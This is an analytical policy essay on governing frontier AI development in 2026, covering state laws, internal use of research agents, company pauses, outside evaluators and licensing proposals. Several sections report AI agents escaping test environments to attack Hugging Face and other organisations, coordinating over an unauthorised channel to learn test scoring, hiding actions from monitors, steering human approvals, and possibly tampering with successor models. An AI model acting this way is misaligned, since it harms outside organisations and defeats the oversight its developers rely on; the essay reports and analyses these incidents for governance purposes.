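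The Illinois audit is the strongest check in the three laws. The auditor can see unredacted documents, must have no financial interest in the company, and is paid regardless of the result. But the audit covers compliance with the law, including the company's own framework, so a company could pass by following a weak framework. None of the three laws gives an official the power to stop a training run or an internal use that looks dangerous.

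The public learns little about internal use. California exempts the summaries from its public records law, and its yearly report on incidents will contain only anonymous totals. Some of this secrecy is reasonable, since a summary might help someone steal a model. Still, people who live with the risk cannot judge whether the company or the state is managing it well.

Residents also cannot turn to their city council, as those of Cambridge did in 1976. SB 53 overrides local rules made since January 2025 on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk. Illinois likewise reserves the regulation of frontier models for the state, which Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) lists among the main differences between the Illinois law and the other two. A single state rule is easier for companies to follow, but residents have lost a way to make a laboratory explain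 its work.

### Why lawmakers exempt research and small firms

Lawmakers exempt research partly to protect academic freedom. The European Union says the AI Act "should respect freedom of science" and should not undermine research and development. New York exempts accredited colleges and universities in the state when they do academic research on AI models. Few scientists would deliberately build misbehaving models for safety research if they needed compliance staff for each experiment.

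As with research reactors, exempting research works best if the projects are small. Few universities could afford a run of 3×10^26 FLOP, but New York's exemption has no size limit. If a donor paid for such a run at a university and the work counted as academic research, the RAISE Act would not apply to it.

The case for sparing small firms is that they have fewer lawyers and less money, and that rules only large companies can afford tend to protect those companies from competition. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which simplifies the AI Act, extends some of the relief for small companies to somewhat bigger ones, on the grounds that growing companies otherwise face the rules for large enterprises as soon as they outgrow the definition of a small one. California's legislature wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier, but acknowledged that their models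 might one day pose catastrophic risks and need more legislation.

Revenue is a reasonable measure of size for a company that lives on its sales, but a poor one for other organisations. Stanford University takes in billions of dollars a year from patients, grants and students, so if it trained a frontier model it would presumably count as a large developer in California. A start-up that had raised just as much from investors would not, because investment is not revenue. A developer's spending would be a better measure of whether it could afford to comply.

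The exemption for work before release also has a practical basis. A developer can't know what a model will do until it has built and tested it, and a law that punished the discovery of dangerous abilities would discourage developers from looking for them. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) warn that triggering regulation based on a model's dangerous properties would create "perverse incentives" of this kind.

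The Digital Omnibus's new ban on AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent rests on similar reasoning. It applies to providers when they put such a system on the market or into service, and it "should not prevent providers from developing the technical capabilities". That makes sense for an image generator, which does no harm until somebody uses it to make the images, but a model that can escape its developer's control might do harm while it is still being tested.

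### Harm before any sale

The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents happened during an evaluation, which a law about products on the market would not normally cover. The definition of catastrophic risk in California's SB 53 is broader and covers a developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a frontier model. But if an attack like this caused no injuries and less than $1 billion in damage, SB 53 would require the developer to report it only if the agents had also deceived the developer in the way the statute describes. A state that wanted warning of serious accidents would need the report even if there had been no deception.

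Ball and Ramakrishnan describe other dangers that can arise without customers. A foreign government might steal an important algorithm and build its own models with it. An employee might sabotage the systems that a laboratory uses to check for danger. A company might use a powerful model to trade on financial markets for its own account. Two models that are each fairly safe could also be dangerous together, for example if a capable agent without knowledge of biological weapons could consult a weaker model that had this knowledge.

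Internal use can also last a long time. Pistillo mentions that OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before releasing it, and a laboratory with no plan to release a model could use it for years. Keeping a model internal prevents misuse by customers, but it also excludes outsiders who might find its faults. Waiting until a model is sold to regulate it is therefore reasonable for risks from users, but a poor rule for risks from the developer or the model itself.

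### Regulating the developer by its spending

Ball and Ramakrishnan propose *entity-based regulation*, which applies to a company and all its risky activities, much as banking rules apply to a whole bank. Their sample wording covers a developer that spent more than $1 billion on research and development of general AI in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one. They offer the figure as an illustration and leave open how strict the duties should be, which could range from publishing information to the kind of constant inspection that nuclear plants receive.

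They argue, in part, that training computation has become a poor guide to ability. In 2024 OpenAI released o1-mini, a small model that reasons at length before answering. It could outperform many frontier models at coding, although it almost certainly took less than 10^26 FLOP to train.

Computation is also hard to count. A developer may use one model to generate training data for another, or restart a failed run from an earlier point, and whether the extra computation belongs in the total is debatable. An AI system might also discover a more efficient design, so that its successor needs too little computation to meet the threshold. SB 53 counts fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, but it does not address these other cases. A regulator without technical training can follow spending more easily than computation.

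Entity-based rules would also suit a laboratory that never releases anything. The state laws mostly require disclosure when a developer releases something new. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest that a covered developer might instead report at regular intervals on any major new abilities or dangerous tendencies in the models it is training, storing or deploying. The example laboratory would then have to report for as long as it kept its model.

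Whether the $1 billion trigger would cover the laboratory depends on its costs. Assume again a chip that does 4×10^14 useful operations a second, and that renting one costs $2 an hour:

3×10^26 ÷ (4×10^14) = 7.5×10^11 chip-seconds

7.5×10^11 ÷ 3,600 seconds in an hour ≈ 208 million chip-hours

208 million × $2 ≈ $417 million

At this price the training run alone would not meet the $1 billion trigger. The laboratory would also need to spend $583 million on staff, data, experiments and failed runs in the same year, which is possible but not certain. The run would reach $1 billion by itself only if a chip cost about $4.80 an hour. A laboratory could also spend $900 million a year for three years, $2.7 billion in all, and never meet the trigger. So the proposal would cover a company like SSI in any year when it spent enough, but it might miss a laboratory whose model is well above California's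 computation threshold.

Ball and Ramakrishnan consider two objections to a spending threshold. The first is that a company might divide its spending among several subsidiaries. But courts and bank regulators already know how to treat related companies as one, and with perhaps five to ten American firms at the frontier, such a division would be easy to spot. They worry more about the second objection, that if dangerous abilities become cheap to develop, many developers below any high threshold will have them. They say they have no very good answer to that. The extreme case would be a project that found a cheap way to build superintelligence.

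They also mention mixed triggers, such as one that covers any company that has trained at least one model with 10^26 FLOP. That would cover the example laboratory whatever it earned or spent, but would bring back the difficulties of counting computation. New York's original test would also have covered the laboratory, since $417 million is well above $100 million.

California could make a similar change. By 1 January 2027, and every year after, its Department of Technology must recommend whether to update SB 53's definitions so that the definition of a large developer applies to "well-resourced frontier developers". A laboratory that can pay for a training run of 3×10^26 FLOP is well resourced in the ordinary sense. The legislature could cover it by extending the definition to developers that spend $100 million on training, even if their revenue is below $500 million. The small companies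 that SB 53 was meant to spare would still be exempt.

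## AI built to do AI research inside companies

Anthropic, OpenAI and their competitors use their most capable models to help design the next ones. They use some of these models only internally, even though customers would pay for them, and in that sense the development is non-commercial. American state laws require the largest companies to summarise the risks of using models internally, but don't give any official the power to stop that use.

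### How agents do research

An AI *agent* is a model that can act through software, for instance by writing and running a program. In automated AI research, a person sets the agent a goal, such as making a training program run faster. The agent writes code, runs an experiment on the company's chips, reads the result and tries again, and it may start other agents to share the work. Researchers put the best ideas into the company's next large training run, and the new model helps with the next round of research. If each round speeds up the one after it, the gains compound. People in the field call this *recursive self-improvement*.

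People still make most of the important choices. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a post about its own staff, divides research into six phases: deciding what to study, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. OpenAI's researchers gave agents more of every kind of work between January and August 2026, but high-level planning was still a tiny part of what the agents produced.

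Companies have a strong incentive to hand over the rest. Suppose that AI makes half of a research project twelve times as fast and leaves the other half alone. The project now takes

0.5 + (0.5 ÷ 12) ≈ 0.54 of the original time

so it goes about 1.8 times as fast. If AI does nine tenths of the work at the same speed, the project takes

0.1 + (0.9 ÷ 12) = 0.175 of the original time

and goes 5.7 times as fast. Engineers call this Amdahl's law. The more a company automates, the more each remaining human step holds it back. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, human code review became the bottleneck at Anthropic as its model Claude wrote more of the code.

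In *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), Pistillo, Mengesha and five colleagues at Apollo Research use *handoff* to mean the gradual transfer of research from people to agents. They divide it into doing the work, reviewing the work and making decisions. They think companies have almost finished handing over the work itself and are quickly handing over the reviewing. Decision-making has been handed over the least, since people still set the overall direction and approve the biggest steps.

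### Why internal use is risky

A research agent has access that no customer has. It works on the code, data and tests used to develop the next model, and it may be able to start other agents and use the company's chips. This makes it very different from Drexler's bounded services. If the agent behaves in ways its developers did not intend, it could alter the training data so that the next model has the same fault, or interfere with the tests that would reveal it. Pistillo and colleagues call this a "misalignment cycle", because each generation could pass the fault to a more capable successor. They present the full cycle as a possibility, and the incidents they cite are of agents that attacked outside websites and companies.

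Testing a model just before its release comes too late for this kind of danger. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives the example of a model that tampers with its successor months before any customer uses either. The risk also depends on how the company monitors its agents and responds when something looks wrong, which outsiders cannot learn by testing the finished model. Tests are also becoming less reliable because models increasingly recognise them and behave differently. Anthropic deliberately trained a misaligned model called Hacker-Opus, and standard tests failed to distinguish it from ordinary models, according to Pistillo and colleagues.

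Automated research could also make AI safer. OpenAI argues that an automated AI researcher could also do safety research and help build defences against other AI systems. But it admits that it does not yet know how to reach full recursive self-improvement safely, and that safety work may not keep pace.

### Measuring how much of the research AI does

Anthropic rates the automation of its research on a six-level scale, from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy). At AL3, AI "collaborates" by doing large pieces of the work under close direction, while people make the judgement calls and put the pieces together. At AL4, AI "leads" by completing most of a task from a high-level request, while people supervise, correct its course and approve the result. Claude led under 1 per cent of Anthropic's AI research and development in February 2026 and 26 per cent in August. More than 90 per cent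 was at AL3 or above, and Anthropic reported no measured category of work in which Claude was fully autonomous.

The rise to 26 per cent in six months is impressive, but the figure measures the share of work that AI leads, which may not correspond to a share of progress. Anthropic also used its own models to make the ratings. Pistillo and colleagues point out that an average can also hide a line of research that AI already runs from start to finish. Across ten equally large lines of research, AI might lead about a quarter of the tasks in each, or every task in two and very few in the other eight. Either pattern could average 26 per cent, but the second would worry a regulator much more.

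OpenAI announced on 6 September 2026 that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", meaning a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. The evidence for the intern comes from OpenAI itself and is mixed. Agents succeeded more often as the year went on, but a person still had to intervene at least once in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours. OpenAI's definition allows for this because it includes human direction, but the result suggests that the system still needs a fair amount of help.

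OpenAI also counts *agent-workdays*, each equal to eight hours of an agent's running time. Its research organisation used 3.1 for every day of human work in mid-August, and 5.7 by November. An agent that ran for eight hours without making progress would still count as a full workday. OpenAI acknowledges that such figures are easy to collect but hard to interpret, partly because the supply of computing power can limit progress however many agents a company runs.

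### Has progress sped up?

The most thorough outside check comes from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a Californian non-profit that tests AI models. It examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed Anthropic staff from 12 August to 29 October 2026. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR's report of 5 November estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice the pace of March 2024 to October 2025, though the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times.

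METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the change. It estimated, again with great uncertainty, that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the acceleration. So if Anthropic used to make one unit of progress a month and now makes two, AI would account for about 0.8 of the extra unit.

Part of the evidence came from models that Anthropic has not released. Anthropic's document on Haiku 5.5, a recent public model, had given a figure of 1.7 times. METR got 1.9 times on Anthropic's index of test scores because it included newer internal models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three of these, whose training runs finished between July and October. Someone who looked only at models on sale would have underestimated how fast the company was progressing.

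There are good reasons to doubt the size of the acceleration. The index measures tasks that are easy to check, and AI may be improving more slowly at messier work. Progress before October 2025 may also have been unusually slow, making the recent pace look faster by comparison. Staff estimated that the latest internal model made them about 12 times as productive, but this figure came from informal Slack polls that METR considered very weak evidence. Even if the estimates were right, the company's progress might only have doubled, because work that didn't speed up would limit the overall gain (Amdahl's law). Thomas Kwa used a bottleneck model of this kind to interpret Anthropic's code output, but he warns that others at METR disagree with his assumptions and conclusions.

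Readers cannot settle the matter themselves because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most useful. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and might give competitors "a roadmap for others to go faster" (statement quoted in ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). Bostrom would recognise the dilemma, since information that lets the public judge the danger may also make the race closer. The redactions still leave the public relying on METR's judgement for an important claim about a company that was preparing to sell shares.

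AI is probably speeding up AI research at Anthropic, but it is hard to say by how much. METR saw no major obstacle to further progress in the next twelve months, but said it had little confidence in that finding.

### Counting permissions and computing power

Automation levels describe how independently an agent works, but not what it can do with that independence. Pistillo and colleagues therefore want companies to also report the permissions and resources that agents can use without human approval. An agent that makes code run faster on a chip can do limited damage if it goes wrong, but one that can also start training runs and change safety tests might affect every later model.

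They would first measure how much computing power agents can allocate to experiments on their own, then add the agents' access to training runs and to the tests used to evaluate models. The measure would include the combined computing power of agents that can coordinate, since a thousand agents with one chip each may be able to pool their chips. A regulator could then plot each company on a chart of autonomy against permissions. The danger is greatest where both are high, and the seven researchers think companies are moving there rapidly.

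A rough calculation shows why training thresholds would miss this. Suppose that a company lets its agents use 1,000 chips as they like, each doing 4×10^14 useful operations a second:

1,000 × (4×10^14) × 86,400 seconds ≈ 3.5×10^22 FLOP a day

At that rate the agents would need almost eight years to use 10^26 FLOP, the American threshold. They could run many small experiments without coming near it or asking anyone's permission.

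The proposal also covers human review, which has become rare. Anthropic's monitoring software flags roughly 100,000 records of agents' work a week on its most-used internal platform, and people look at about 50. Since the software flags one or two records in every thousand, people see at most about one record in a million. If an incident produced 5,000 serious flags, reviewing them at the usual rate would take 100 weeks, though a company would presumably work faster in an emergency.

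Pistillo and colleagues suggest testing whether review works by planting flaws in agents' work and counting how many get past both the software and the human reviewers. American airport security already tests screeners in a similar way, by projecting fake images of weapons onto their X-ray displays. Companies would also measure how long after an agent's action a person fixes the problem.

Companies would publish a list of decisions that only people may make, such as approving a large training run or weakening the monitoring of agents. A signature alone would be weak evidence that a person had made the decision independently. In one trial at Anthropic, AI agents had secret instructions to favour one option, and people chose that option 86 per cent of the time, although the figure does not show how many would have chosen it anyway. The paper suggests slipping bad proposals in among the real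 ones and reporting how often people reject the bad ones.

These measures are sensible but need sharper definitions. If a manager approves a month's computing budget in advance, it is unclear whether an agent that spends it on the 20th is acting at its own discretion. The paper also does not set a level at which a company should stop. It calls for the government's Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence to turn the list into a reporting standard. Apollo sells monitoring tools and works as an outside evaluator, so it would benefit if such checks became normal.

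### The Hugging Face intrusion

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The agents were supposed to stay inside a closed test environment. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, but OpenAI did not find until 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out.

OpenAI published a technical report in August, and METR published a separate investigation on 26 August. METR counted about 1,200 agents, which exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through an unauthorised channel. About 700 of them joined the attack, and they seem to have been trying mainly to learn how the test was scored. This looks like an example of the gap Ecoffet and colleagues described between what an experimenter wants and what the agents pursue.

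The intrusion did limited damage compared with the disasters people fear from superintelligence. OpenAI eventually contained the agents, but it took the company a week to connect the attack with its own test. According to Apollo Research, a test of the finished model could not have caught the problem, because the problem arose much earlier in development.

Other companies had similar incidents. Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests, and news organisations later reported intrusions by Google's and Meta's AI. On 25 September OpenAI disclosed that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on American government websites over the summer. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reported that agents dealing with the Securities and Exchange Commission had copied public information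 and posted it elsewhere on the internet without being told to. By late October, OpenAI had informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

### The pauses, in order

OpenAI began its first pause on 20 July by shutting down the service it used for training, which it then restored with tighter restrictions. It also stopped *reinforcement learning* for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In reinforcement learning, a model tries things and the developer's software strengthens whatever scores well. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* on 18 August that the company had also moved resources to safety.

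On 7 August, preliminary evidence suggested that a new model called Astra might have critical hacking abilities, so OpenAI restricted work on it further. In the following week, the chips allocated to Astra-class experiments fell by 59.2 per cent. But researchers moved to other models, and the increase in those models' share of the chips offset about 85 per cent of that fall. These figures, which OpenAI published, suggest that when a company pauses work on one model, it will use the computing power for others.

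On 31 August, Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had halted external hacking tests and paused its riskier reinforcement-learning exercises for several weeks.

OpenAI's next pause followed an incident on 20 September, in which an agent in a training run got limited access to the internet and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring software flagged the behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began to review it three minutes later, but OpenAI took another two and a half hours to stop the run. By 25 September it had paused training, testing and most other use of its most capable models. The company said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", and Condon reported that it expected to pause again.

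Reuters reported on 28 September, citing the Wall Street Journal, that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits. Shelving a release protects customers, but the company may still use the model internally, where many of the summer's incidents began.

Training resumed on 1 October, about six days after the pause became public, but OpenAI did not announce the restart until 23 October. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the company had blocked internet access and assigned teams of agents to try to break out of their restricted environments, so that it could fix the flaws they found. On 22 October, METR and the safety group Redwood Research described further weaknesses they had found in a pilot review, including one that agents could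 have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched everything that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified this.

The companies made all these decisions themselves. No regulator ordered a pause or had to approve a restart, and President Trump said in September that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". OpenAI deserves some credit for stopping when nobody could force it to. However, the company that bears the losses from a pause also decides when it is safe enough to end it.

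### Who can stop a laboratory

Several arrangements now claim to provide a check on internal research:

| Arrangement | What it can stop | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| Company policies | Training, internal use or release | The company's own leaders; California can fine a large developer for breaking its published framework |
| Safety cases before training | A training run, if somebody has to approve the case | Only the company at present |
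| Embedded outside evaluators | Nothing directly, though they can publish what they find | The company controls access; evaluators can object in public |
| *Pacing the Frontier* letter | Nothing directly | Employees, if they refuse to do the work |
| White House accord | Nothing directly | Nobody |

Company policies have the widest reach, because a company's leaders can stop anything it does. But those leaders can also rewrite the policy. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause if it lacked adequate safeguards in February 2026, when it replaced its Responsible Scaling Policy. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by the commentator Mowshowitz, describes the new version as a plan of action, which Anthropic can change at any time. He thinks its most useful parts are regular risk reports and the points at which executives, the board or the company's trust can veto a big advance.

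The policy also has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI". In November Anthropic told investors that it might soon meet this threshold. Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Ajeya Cotra of METR thought it already had. The disagreement has little practical effect as long as Anthropic decides whether the threshold has been met. The company is considering requiring human approval for certain decisions as agents do more research, but has not specified which ones.

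A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that an activity is safe enough to go ahead. A safety case required before training would come before anyone could test the model, so it would have to rely mostly on containment: where the model will run, what it can reach, and how quickly somebody can switch it off. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI began to require stronger evidence of safe behaviour throughout training. This is a step in that direction, but OpenAI's own staff assess the evidence.

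METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports suggest that outsiders should assess companies' safety arguments. In May, METR (2026) judged that the February report's argument about automated research did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it used a staff survey with a small sample and poorly framed questions. METR also compared the public and private versions of the August report and found that the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration", according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. These criticisms are valuable, but Anthropic did not need METR's approval to continue, whereas a reactor operator cannot start building until the regulator accepts its case.

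Embedded evaluators see more than ordinary reviewers because they work inside the company. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to hosting them in a 12 September essay that also urged the industry to slow down, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would host them too. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, announced that the company had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. Six METR staff have offices, company computers and roughly the access of Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. They are not allowed to see customer data, legally privileged information or the models' architecture. Not seeing the architecture could be a serious gap if a new design makes a model harder to monitor.

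Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, though it can demand narrow redactions, and METR can say publicly that it disagrees with a redaction. Other evaluators have less freedom, and those on the lowest of Anthropic's three tiers need its permission to publish. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors, including METR and Apollo. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access Altman had promised.

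Independence is another difficulty. METR says on its *Featured Research* page that it accepts no payment for this work, though AI companies give it access and free use of their models. The companies still choose their evaluators and decide what those evaluators may examine. During METR's assessment of Anthropic, for example, a planned check on how much computing power went to safety was dropped midway. An evaluator that companies can exclude has less freedom than an inspector with a legal right to enter, even if both are equally honest.

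Many of the people who do the research also want it to slow down. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open statement, *Pacing the Frontier*, though signing did not commit them to stop work. Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had called for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules. OpenAI's staff reversed Altman's dismissal in 2023 by threatening to leave, so employees probably have more power over a laboratory than any of the outside evaluators if enough of them choose to use it, though doing so would put their own shares at risk.

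A company that stops alone may fall behind, so Anthropic has argued for a way to slow or pause several laboratories in several countries at once, with each able to verify that the others have stopped. No such mechanism exists yet. The closest thing to a joint commitment in the United States is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September 2026. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) lists the accord's signatories as Trump and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia.

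The accord is voluntary and relies mainly on internal and external auditors to assess safety, which Trump calls "self-policing". It has had some effect, since Anthropic and OpenAI cited it when they announced their evaluators. But companies can legally ignore it, and Congress has yet to pass bills that would make independent evaluation compulsory. The signatories AP lists include nobody from Safe Superintelligence Inc., the best-known laboratory with superintelligence as its only goal.

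## Licences to build or release advanced AI

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic decided for themselves when to stop and restart training. A licensing system would give at least part of that decision to a regulator. A *licence* is permission that a developer must get in advance and the regulator can refuse, so it is stronger than the statements that New York and Illinois require. How much a licence controls depends largely on when the developer has to apply.

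### Data centre, training run or release

*Licensing Frontier AI Development* (Smith 2024), an analysis for the legal website Lawfare, divides the making of a frontier model into three stages. A company buys or rents a large cluster of chips, trains a model on it, and then deploys the model by selling access or publishing the weights. A government could require a separate licence at each stage, or issue one licence at the start with conditions on the later stages.

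Smith uses Microsoft and OpenAI as an example. Microsoft would need a licence for its data centre, while OpenAI would need one to train a model there and another to offer the model to customers. Each application would require different evidence:

| Licence for | What the applicant has to show | What this licence would miss on its own |
|---|---|---|
| The data centre | Secure buildings and hardware | What an approved customer trains there |
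| The training run | Protection of the weights from thieves and disloyal staff; tests of the model's abilities at regular intervals | Abilities that people discover only after training |
| The release | Test results showing safe behaviour; repairs for any faults; a plan to monitor use | Any model that the developer keeps in-house |

A laboratory that never releases its model would never apply for a release licence. Smith suggests that the licence could also depend on how safely the developer had trained the model, but this condition would only influence developers who hope to release one. He also points out that a foreign government could steal a model from a poorly secured data centre during training.

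A training licence covers in-house models, but the regulator has to decide whether to grant it before the model exists. Repeated testing during training helps with this. For example, the regulator could require tests at 10^25 FLOP and each time the total doubles. A developer planning to use 3×10^26 FLOP would then have to stop and test at 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16×10^25 FLOP, and the regulator could end the run at any of those points. Almost half of the computation would still come after the last test.

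Smith wrote in 2024 that the science of testing AI was "very much in its infancy", and models have since become better at recognising when they are being tested. A good test result is therefore weak evidence that a model is safe. A sensible regulator would also want proof that the developer could contain the model and switch it off.

### ControlAI's three licences

ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems* describes a full licensing scheme. ControlAI, which campaigns against the development of superintelligence, wants Congress to turn the US AI Safety Institute, founded in 2023, into an independent regulator. The president would nominate its commissioners and the Senate would confirm them. Their terms would end at different times, and neither party could hold more than a bare majority of the seats. The regulator would issue three kinds of licence:

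- A *training licence* for any run above 10^25 FLOP. The applicant would submit a detailed plan for managing the risks, including how to shut the system down.
- A *compute licence* for data centres and cloud companies that can perform more than 10^17 FLOP per second. They would have to keep track of their hardware and check who their customers were.
- An *application licence* for anyone building a product on a licensed model. The developer would declare what the product was for, and close copies of approved products would get automatic approval.

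A laboratory with no revenue would need a training licence on the same terms as OpenAI. The threshold is a tenth of the one in the American state laws. The compute licence would apply to far smaller operations. Assume again that a chip does 4×10^14 useful operations a second:

10^17 ÷ (4×10^14) = 250 chips

10^25 ÷ 10^17 = 10^8 seconds, or about 3.2 years

A data centre with slightly more than 250 chips would need a compute licence, even though it would take about three years to reach the training threshold. The licence would help a regulator supervise the small experiments that AI research agents run. But it only requires the data centre to know its customers, so a company whose agents used its own chips would mostly be checking on itself.

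ControlAI would also forbid some abilities, even in models below the thresholds, which makes its scheme partly a licensed regime and partly a restricted one. AI must not surpass human intelligence in general tasks, break out of its designated environment, or improve other AI systems. Another rule is garbled but seems to require a robust safety case showing that a system will stay predictable and controllable. Read literally, the rule against AI improving AI would outlaw much of the daily work at Anthropic and OpenAI. SSI could not get permission to build the system it was founded to develop.

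A board of experts would set the thresholds and could lower them as algorithms improved. It could also order a dangerous model shut down. Companies would pay for the regulator through fees, as drug companies help to pay for the US Food and Drug Administration. The fees would let the regulator hire technical staff, but very few companies train frontier models, and it would lose income if it refused their applications. Congress could avoid this by making the fees the same whatever the regulator decided. The scheme doesn't specify how much evidence a licence would require or how a rejected applicant could appeal.

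### Executive Order 14409

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unusually strong hacking abilities, and the Trump administration began work on a response. On 2 June the president signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It gave federal agencies 60 days to build a classified benchmark of how well AI models can hack. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".

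The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework under which a developer can ask whether a model it is working on is covered, give the government access to it, and help the government choose "trusted partners" who will receive it early. The government gets up to 30 days with the model before those partners do, so the public might wait longer than 30 days.

The order does little about development that never leads to a product. The review period ends when a developer shares its model with partners, so it has no end date for a laboratory that shares with nobody. The order also would not cover a model that was excellent at designing its successors but mediocre at hacking.

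*Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Congressional Research Service briefing for Congress, says Trump's AI cybersecurity order stops short of formal licensing. It warns that major developers may decline to take part and that the review may be too short to find every danger. *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), an alert from the law firm Ropes & Gray, also calls the framework voluntary in form, but stresses that the order creates extensive arrangements for examining models before release.

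### Export controls on two Claude models

On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, as Kahn (2026) reported in Fortune. The ban applied to foreigners "whether inside or outside the United States", according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Anthropic could not reliably separate foreign users from American ones, so it switched both models off for every customer.

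The government did not publish the order. According to the legal website Just Security, it most likely rested on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets the Commerce Department privately tell a company that it needs a licence for a particular export. The department has often done this by letter to firms that sell chip-making equipment to China. HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5* reports that the letter to Anthropic cited the part of the Act on emerging technologies and required an individual licence before the company shared either model with a foreigner.

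It is doubtful that export law extends this far. American rules can treat showing controlled technology to a foreigner as an export even if both people are in the United States. But a customer who asks Claude a question receives only an answer, not the model. An essay in the Harvard Law Review points out that the letter targeted the models themselves, not particular answers. Even if the department was concerned about answers that users might obtain in future, potential access does not count as a release under its own earlier guidance.

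The department later relaxed the ban. Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain* quotes a letter that let Anthropic share Mythos with a list of approved organisations and with its own foreign employees. Everhem's *The Anatomy of Algorithmic Export Control Revocation*, the only source for the date, says access to both models returned worldwide on 1 July, 19 days after the ban began.

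The exemption for Anthropic's foreign employees suggests that the original ban had applied to them. If so, it was a rare case of the American government restricting the use of a frontier model inside the company that built it. But the ban depended on nationality, which has nothing to do with whether a model is under control. American researchers could still use Mythos to build its successor, but their foreign colleagues could not. The ban would have had little effect on a laboratory with only American employees and no customers.

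### Does this amount to licensing?

*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, an article from the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that the president took control of AI releases without a law to authorise it. It accepts that no single step created a licensing system, but cites the events that followed. On 26 June OpenAI introduced GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners, although it had planned to release the model to everyone, and said that the government had asked for this. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch. OpenAI complied with a mere request because it had just seen what happened to Anthropic.

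Reddy, in *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*, gives two reasons companies would join even without a threat. The benchmark is secret, so a developer must approach the government to find out whether its model is covered. Developers that take part also get a say in who receives early access. Reddy acknowledges that a developer could decline and bet that the government would do nothing, which would make the framework irrelevant, but he finds that unlikely after June.

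The order's text only partly supports the Center for American Progress, which calls the export controls a stark contradiction of the order. The order disclaims any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement", but that clause applies only to its section on frontier models. Section 5 leaves every agency's existing legal powers intact, and the Commerce Department used one of them to impose the controls. The department did not break the order, although a company that had read the disclaimer might reasonably have felt misled.

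The think tank is right that the framework lacks statutory authority, since no statute obliges a developer to show its models to the government before release. The department did rely on a statute for its ban on the two Claude models, though that statute may not cover them. While the ban lasted, Anthropic faced a licence requirement in the ordinary legal sense, so "de facto" is too weak for that episode. The term fits the launch of GPT-5.6 better, because OpenAI agreed to a request and outsiders don't know what would have happened if it had refused.

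The arrangement covers much less than a real licensing system would. Companies still need no permission to train a model or use it internally. The arrangement also lacks features that make a licence acceptable to the people it affects, such as public standards, written reasons and a right of appeal. The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August but did not publish it. The Center for American Progress describes a hypothetical president who, before an election, secretly approves one party's national committee as a trusted partner and leaves out the other. The Center has no evidence that this has happened, but under secret rules the public might never find out.

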